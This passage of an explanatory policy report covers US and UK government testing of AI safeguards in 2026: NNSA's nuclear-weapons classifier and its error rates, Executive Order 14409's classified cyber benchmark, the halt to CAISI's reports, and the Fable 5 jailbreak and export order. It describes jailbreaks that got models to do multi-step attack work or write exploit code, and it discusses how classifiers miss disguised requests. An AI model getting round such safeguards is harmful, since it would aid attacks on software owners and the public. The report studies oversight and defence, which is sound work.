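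The main weakness of this method is that Anthropic can check whether the classifier follows the list but not whether the list is complete. If NNSA left out an indicator because it would have revealed too much, the classifier may miss the most dangerous conversations. Only NNSA could catch such a gap, by testing the finished system against what it knows.

Anthropic also did not report what NNSA's staff found in their year of red-teaming, including whether Claude ever gave a dangerous answer. The public therefore learned about a new safeguard without learning of any flaws that might have made it necessary.

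### What the 94.8 percent measures

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons prompts it should have flagged and flagged none of the harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

All of the classifier's errors were harmful prompts that it missed. These made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the harmful ones, so about 73 percent of the prompts in the test were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

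Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to establish that false alarms will be rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 percent of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on a test of this size about once in twenty tries. In real use, almost all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If ten of 100,000 such conversations were real attempts to learn about weapons, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them. If it also flagged 1 percent of the rest, reviewers would have to find those few among about 1,000 false alarms.

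Anthropic wrote that the test suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. But after release, when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The two systems together are probably much better than the first alone, but Anthropic published no error rate for the combination.

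The detection rate comes from test prompts that Anthropic described as clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and real conversations are often less clear. Anthropic did not report testing the classifier against people trying to disguise their questions, although the institutes ran this kind of test on its biological safeguards. It also did not say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the system, and reused prompts would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

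The best evidence from real use comes from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who set off the classifier during routine attacks without knowing about it. Anthropic did not say how many of their attempts got past it. At the time, the classifier was experimental and monitored only part of Claude's traffic, so a malicious user might not have encountered it at all.

The 94.8 percent is thus the share of fairly obvious artificial examples that the classifier recognised. This is useful because a classifier that failed such a test would be worthless, but it does not measure how often a determined attacker would get through.

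Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. This would be an advantage of the method, because once the experts have produced a list they can share, several companies can use it without each needing a year of red-teaming.

### Executive Order 14409

The nuclear project grew out of one company's cooperation with one agency. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for using classified expertise to test models' hacking abilities and invited all developers of advanced models to take part. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for testing models before release.

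| Body | Part in the scheme |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Develops the benchmark and the framework jointly with NSA and CISA |
| NSA | Helps to develop both, and its director decides which models are covered |
| CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Helps to develop both and advises NSA's director on which models to cover |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises on the benchmark, the framework and the choice of models |
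| NIST, the parent agency of CAISI | Advises the three lead bodies through the Commerce Department |

The benchmark measures how good a model is at cyber tasks. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets this definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get hold of it.

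The 30 days are a maximum, and they come before the release to partners. The public release may be later still. An earlier draft of the order had 90 days, according to CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a set of comments on the order by the think tank's researchers. Some people in the industry had complained that this was too long for their release schedules. Thirty days should be enough to measure what a model can do, but it would be tight for repeated rounds of attack and repair like those between UK AISI and OpenAI, which took months.

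But the order doesn't ask for such rounds. Its section on testing covers models' cyber capabilities and does not mention safeguards or jailbreaks. NSA might establish that a model is very good at hacking without finding out whether an ordinary customer can get it to hack. Whether customers can do so matters a lot once a model is on general sale, as the case of GPT-5.5 showed. The benchmark also leaves out biological and nuclear risks, and the framework does not cover models that a company uses only internally. James Sanders, one of the CNAS researchers, worried that the exemption for internal use could encourage companies to keep more of their use of new models in-house.

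The choice of NSA surprised some specialists. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* had reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release. Daniel Remler of CNAS called it "a mystery" why the centre was not at least a co-lead, and warned that an intelligence agency in this role might put off allies considering buying American technology. NSA is clearly qualified in one respect, because it attacks computer networks itself and so knows how states do it. CAISI has more experience of testing models and talking to developers about the results. The order would have made better use of both by giving them the job together.

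The order explicitly rules out any compulsory licence for new models. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the benchmark a sturdy foundation for reviewing models but argues that the administration has undermined it by allowing developers to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers cannot really refuse. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after the administration had approved in July.

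Both criticisms have merit. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had no formal protection if it did. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, so refusing would have been risky. The order also includes no process for the two sides to settle a disagreement about whether a model is covered.

Another part of the order creates a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. The government will run it with AI companies and infrastructure operators who choose to join, and it would help them find, confirm and patch the flaws. It differs from the clearinghouse for jailbreaks that some researchers have proposed.

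### A framework that remains secret

The administration finished the framework around its 1 August deadline. On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official had confirmed this but gave no details of the framework's contents. The next day, several large technology companies went to Washington to review the document. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it.

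Journalists learned a little about the tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, wrote that they assess models' offensive cyber abilities. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported a large exception for lower-cost open models. The exception is easy to defend on practical grounds, because the government can download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission. But it can do so only after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

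On 10 September the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit group Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group wanted the text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis for the scheme.

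The first result was 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement about further documents in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce the important ones.

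In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and cited a law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of internal deliberations. In early November the framework was still unpublished, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons were good enough.

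Twenty-eight of the listed records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name the trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore already choosing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The earliest message is from the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, so it may concern that model, but the list does not name any models.

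The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark's questions secret, and perhaps the threshold too. The case for keeping all seven pages of the framework secret is weaker, because the White House had gone through a draft with several companies. The framework presumably also contains ordinary rules, such as how a developer applies and how long the government has to reply, and publishing those would not help a foreign hacker. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, argued in *Cato's Londoño* (2026) that a voluntary framework nobody can read will not reassure anyone.

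### How UK AISI draws on security agencies

UK AISI is separate from Britain's intelligence agencies but works with them. It wrote its advice on reporting jailbreaks with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. The institute and its national security partners share knowledge with each other.

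Anthropic valued its collaboration with UK AISI and CAISI partly because the testers understood intelligence work. In return, Anthropic gave them confidential material, including its criteria for judging the models' answers. With NNSA, the sensitive material had mostly gone from the government to the company. The British and American testers could explain a jailbreak to Anthropic in full because the jailbreak was not classified, even if classified knowledge had helped them decide where to look.

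The advantage of this arrangement over the American order is that UK AISI can take advice from people with access to secrets and still publish research, as it did with Boundary Point Jailbreaking. But outsiders can't tell how much the agencies contributed to any particular test, or whether they asked the institute to leave something out.

The American framework may also affect UK AISI directly. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders could not determine whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose the early access to American models on which much of its testing depends.

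### Better judges and weaker checks

Some tests can be done well only with classified expertise. That expertise can also help developers avoid needless restrictions. Without NNSA's list, a cautious company might block every question about uranium, including those from nuclear engineering students. Keeping the test questions secret also prevents a developer from training its model to do well or badly on them.

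Classified testing hurts developers first, because they have no right to an explanation. Under the order, the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration in June about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In that letter, *CAISI Letter* (2026), he interpreted the order as also letting the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments. The wording is ambiguous, and the director may only have authority to decide which models are covered.

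A verdict without details is of little use for fixing a model. If the editor tells the publisher only that the chatbot failed on three questions out of ten, the programmers don't know what to change. They will probably make the classifier stricter about everything, which may still not change the three answers.

The developer's engineers could change something and ask for a retest, but after enough attempts they could work out which answers the agency objects to from the pass or fail results alone. Boundary Point Jailbreaking relies on the same principle. An agency that wants to protect its secrets therefore has a reason to limit retests, even though the work with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that repeated testing improves safeguards most. Giving a few of the engineers security clearances would help only partly, since they could not explain the problem to their colleagues.

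Testers of AI models commonly hide their questions but publish their methods and results. Sanders pointed out in his comments for CNAS that classifying the whole process is unusual and requires much more trust. As models improve, a fixed threshold would cover more and more of them, while a rising one would cover only the best. If the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell which policy the government has chosen or whether it treats all companies alike.

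Another reason to want a check is that NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it may want to use the same hacking abilities that it is supposed to assess. The Congressional Research Service notes that three days after the order, Trump told security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The order requires limits on how the government uses the models it receives for testing, but those limits are not public. The research service also warned that gathering confidential details about many companies' models in one place would attract hackers.

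NSA now sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models as a third party, which would not require publishing any secrets. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, while the agencies would keep the final decision.

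This would probably catch technical errors. It would protect less against political pressure, because these centres would be less independent of the Defense Department than of OpenAI. They depend on government contracts, many of them from that department, which includes the NSA.

NSA could also write a list of warning signs at a level of classification that developers can see, as NNSA did for the nuclear project, and explain a failed test by pointing to items on the list. The list would need more upkeep than NNSA's because hacking methods change much faster than the physics of nuclear weapons, but it would still give developers something to fix. NSA could also publish how many models it had tested, and how many it had retested after a fix, without revealing any test questions.

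## The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026, while the administration was preparing its classified tests, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments of AI models. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, first reported the instruction on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's report, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction but did not name the others.

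According to Gizmodo, the officials wanted CAISI to pause its reports while the administration carried out the order. The administration finished its testing framework around 1 August, but in November an Associated Press story on ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May, including some of advanced models that their developers had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Only a few of these evaluations seem to have led to public reports, so the halt affected a small part of the centre's work, though it was the only part that outsiders could see.

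### The government's reasons

The Journal's sources linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House did not publicly explain the decision. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed.

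The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously justify the halt. Criminals could use a report that a model is good at hacking to choose which model to try, though they could also learn this from the developer's advertising, and they would still have to work out how to get past the safeguards.

A better argument is that CAISI's reports could have revealed part of the classified benchmark. If CAISI had published a hacking score for every model, outsiders who learned which models the NSA was treating as covered could have estimated its secret threshold.

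Rivalry may also have contributed to the halt. Some officials told the Journal that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported nine days later that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A small centre that published its own verdicts could easily have been unwelcome while several offices were competing to lead on AI. However, neither report shows that rivalry caused the halt.

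### Three heads in four months

CAISI was in a weak position to resist. In April the White House had removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Accounts differ on whether he left the centre altogether. The Associated Press wrote that the government had fired him, but *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) corrected an earlier version that had said he would leave CAISI.

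His replacement, Chris Fall, lasted three months. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A Commerce official said that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became acting director of CAISI.

In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna wrote on one page that Fall had resigned and on the next that public reporting indicated the White House had "abruptly ousted" him. Two of the articles he cited for the ousting can't support it, because the Journal published its story six weeks before Fall left and Transformer described only the removal of Burns. An official can resign under pressure, but the published evidence that Fall was ousted is much weaker than the evidence that Burns was.

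Commerce said in July that it expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. The centre still had none on 8 November, almost sixteen weeks later. Raman also had to run the rest of NIST, which probably left him little time to argue with the White House about CAISI's reports.

### Closer ties to the White House

Cairncross may already have had some authority over CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that six months earlier Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to co-manage the centre. That would have been around April, when the White House removed Burns.

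The same report said the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. This was probably the same change, or part of it. CAISI formally remained in the Commerce Department.

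Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money by being closer to the president. The second view has some merit, because Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the government's biggest AI decisions that summer. But one of the officials who would now supervise CAISI's staff had helped stop its public reports. The move could therefore make CAISI more influential inside the government but even less likely to publish.

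The White House could do all this without asking Congress because no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write them into law and raise the centre's funding to $20 million, from about $15 million this year including a loan, according to Transformer. The bill would make the centre harder to dismantle, but it would protect the centre's reports only if it also required their publication.

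### The letters from Congress

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in June about the halt. He argued that public findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He cited two reports, both about DeepSeek. He supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but wanted CAISI to work alongside the agency. He also wanted CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible", which leaves the White House plenty of room to decide what is possible. His press release, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), is blunter than the letter.

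Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His letter of 13 August, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), asked Lutnick to justify the changes of leadership, the halt and the removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements. The removal came before the halt. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Nobody has reported that the agreements themselves ended.

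Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to research this and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". The objection is effective because it holds the administration to its own policy, though officials could cite "as appropriate" to justify not publishing.

Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. Neither he nor Budd appears to have received a public reply. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

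Both men took their examples from Chinese models. Budd's request covered CAISI's research on advanced models in general, so it included American ones, but neither letter singled out the flaws CAISI finds in American models.

### What CAISI still published

CAISI still published some reports over the summer. On 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's story, it released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on an open-weight model from a Chinese company. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI released a shorter joint report on another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Associated Press's statement that the centre had stopped publishing is therefore too broad for the summer, although it may be accurate for the autumn.

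The GLM-5.2 report shows how useful a public assessment can be. CAISI gave the model 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But the model never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to work as an agent and turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A company that had tested only the first kind of request would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

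GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested, but none of the 31 public agent-hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded. CAISI's automated system for inventing new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones.

CAISI also checked an advertising claim by the developer, Z.ai, that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI had written itself and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

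American models appeared in the report only for comparison, but the comparison included their hacking scores:

| Model | Developer | Developing attacks from known flaws (%) | Solving hacking exercises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4 | 39.3 |

CAISI tested versions of the American models without their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure as much of the models' ability as possible. Someone trying to estimate the NSA's threshold would want figures like these, and one of the models is Mythos, which the Journal's sources had named as a cause for concern. If the government stopped the reports to keep such information secret, it is hard to see why it allowed this table.

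The pause may have ended by July, or officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, which would fit CAISI's duty to look for weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems. Budd's letter, which specifically defended that work, may have helped. An exception seems more likely, because CAISI does not appear to have followed these two reports with any on an American model.

The report on GLM-5.2 has sections on capabilities, agent security and safeguards but none on censorship. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek did cover censorship, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. CAISI may have dropped the subject for reasons unrelated to the halt, such as limited staff. The omission matters because a private report can't correct censorship. A developer may want to fix a jailbreak, but it usually builds censorship in on purpose or because the law requires it, so users can protect themselves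 only if someone tells them about it.

### Whether flaws still reach developers

The halt applied to public reports, so CAISI could still tell a developer about a flaw. NIST wrote in May that the centre's agreements supported information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, and that developers often gave it models with reduced or no safeguards. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing as before.

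There is less evidence that this work still leads to fixes. Transformer examined the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI but none to CAISI. A year earlier, OpenAI had been willing to credit CAISI publicly with finding the attack on ChatGPT Agent.

The simplest explanation is that CAISI found less. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. CAISI may also have spent more of its time measuring what models can do than attacking their safeguards. Secrecy is another possible explanation, because CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and a developer could not describe those findings in a system card even if it had fixed every flaw. CAISI can therefore probably still report flaws to developers, but outsiders can't tell how much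 it reports.

### Whether anyone else can learn of them

Suppose CAISI finds a jailbreak in the model that runs the detective-novel publisher's chatbot. CAISI tells the model's developer, which takes three months to fix the flaw. Nobody tells the publisher, because it is only a customer, and readers may be extracting the murderers' names all that time. If CAISI had announced that the model had a serious unfixed flaw, without explaining the flaw, the publisher could have taken the chatbot offline or watched it more closely.

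The halt makes such announcements much less likely for American models. Customers can still read what developers choose to disclose and what UK AISI publishes, but neither is an independent American source. The White House's testing framework is not a substitute, since only participating companies would see its details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

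Hickok (2026) predicted much of this in June, in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. She expected developers to learn their own models' scores while the public learned nothing, and noted that the order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. She considered the halt at CAISI censorship of a civilian body whose work was meant to be public. She contrasted the secrecy with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria or keeps records that courts and journalists can later examine.

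The Associated Press made a similar comparison with crash tests, whose results the government shares with the public. The comparison is fair up to a point, but unlike a crash test result, a detailed account of a jailbreak can help someone carry out an attack. CAISI avoided this problem in its report on GLM-5.2, which described where the safeguards failed and how the model compared with others without printing the attacks. It could report on American models in the same way.

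## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak that led to an export-control order

On 9 June 2026, the day the Wall Street Journal reported the halt to CAISI's publications, Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, was the same model with extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological misuse. Three days later, after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw both versions worldwide.

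| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

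The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of an advanced AI model, according to Herrera and Nolan's Fortune article *The week that changed AI* (2026).

### What the institutes had tested

Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the design Anthropic described in January, a probe followed by a classifier. If the system blocks a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

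UK AISI received the launch version of these safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. UK AISI called these results interim and warned against judging the safeguards' strength by these times, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

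The institute had also tested early versions of Mythos 5 for hacking ability. It judged that the model could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them, which made Fable 5's safeguards very important.

CAISI's part before the release is harder to establish. The system card's cybersecurity section does not name it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, that the US government had helped red-team the safeguards in the weeks before launch, but it did not say which agency. The system card also mentions an unnamed partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks on the launch version and got no harmful answers. CAISI used 30 public jailbreaks in its July report on GLM-5.2, so it may have been this partner, but the matching number could be a coincidence.

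A person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Any approval must have been informal, because the administration did not finish its framework for such tests until August.

Private testers also had little success. By 5 June, participants in a public bounty had made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a particular task. Most of the red-teaming before launch used offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware or taking over a target system. These tests could easily have missed requests like those of Amazon's researchers, which looked much more innocent. The two successes in the bounty were on simpler tasks that a defender might also want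 done, which gave some warning of where the safeguards were weak.

### How the finding reached the government

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and offers Claude models to its cloud customers. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing the new model and promptly told Anthropic. This was ordinary private disclosure until Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him.

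Other reports make the route look less accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by Friday morning. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Fortune (2026) could not establish whether that was why Amazon had run its tests.

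Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was a job for another part of the department and cited CAISI. That suggests CAISI assessed the risk before the order, but he did not say what it had tested or found. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

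The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

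This dispute would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 made little difference to them, but the government might still worry about who they were.

### Whether Anthropic could have fixed it first

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), David Sacks, an administration adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei had declined. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official said the company had not taken the request seriously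 enough.

Anthropic's side described a much shorter exchange. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic probably could have paused Fable 5 that afternoon but chose not to because it considered the finding minor. Ninety minutes was too short to repair the model by retraining a classifier and checking that it worked. Anthropic had estimated in 2025 that even a simple fix to its classifiers would take one to ten days, and Fable 5 had been out for only three. By the evening, the government wanted the models offline anyway. When Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to point out that the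 order would force them offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### Why a rule on nationality shut down the models worldwide

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and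 did not need to.

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it, which is known as a "deemed export". The letter applied this idea to the use of a model, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a customer in Paris, an Indian student in Ohio or its own foreign engineers in San Francisco.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, since an internet address only suggests where someone is. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, so the only safe way to comply that evening was to switch the models off for everyone.

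The order restricted access by nationality, which was a poor way to address a jailbreak. Read literally, it would have let an American criminal keep using the method and stopped a Canadian hospital from using Fable 5 to check its own software. The Commerce Department may have chosen export controls because it had few other ways to compel the company, since the testing scheme in Executive Order 14409 was voluntary.

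The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Anthropic's customers send requests to its servers and get answers back, but do not receive a copy of the model. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software is not an export, and Congress is considering a bill that would give the bureau power over such access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research organisation LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it within three weeks, so the courts may never decide whether the department had power over remote access.

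### The security case and the reply

The government's case starts with the underlying model's abilities. When Anthropic tested several models on part of Firefox with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working attack in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards would gain abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities.

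Anthropic denied that the jailbreak had done this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

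Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask, and that AI models need to be able to answer them. Fortune (2026) noted that she had held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and asking the government to lift the restrictions.

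As with GPT-5.5, such requests are hard to classify because defenders and attackers can word them the same way. An editor might ask the detective-novel chatbot to check the last chapter for contradictions, and a reader who wants to spoil the ending might make the same request.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the method, which might have found more in difficult software, where Fable 5 is much better than the other models. It also does not cover whatever the other five companies found. The government published no example of Fable 5 doing something that weaker models could not, though a single one would have answered both points. Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor is therefore more convincing on the public evidence. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by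 the think tank CNAS on 26 June, still described the severity as contested.

Anthropic overstated its case in one respect. It wrote on 12 June that the potential jailbreaks it knew of had produced only harmless answers or minor findings. Three days earlier, it had reported in its system card that UK AISI could sometimes get Fable 5 to complete several steps of malicious work. Anthropic may have meant only reports it received after the release, but it did not say so.

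UK AISI's jailbreak looks more serious than Amazon's, yet it had been public since launch day and had not delayed the release. How the news reached the government probably affected its response more than severity did. UK AISI's finding was on page 66 of a system card more than 300 pages long, while Amazon's chief executive personally told the Treasury secretary about his company's finding.

### CAISI's test of the fix

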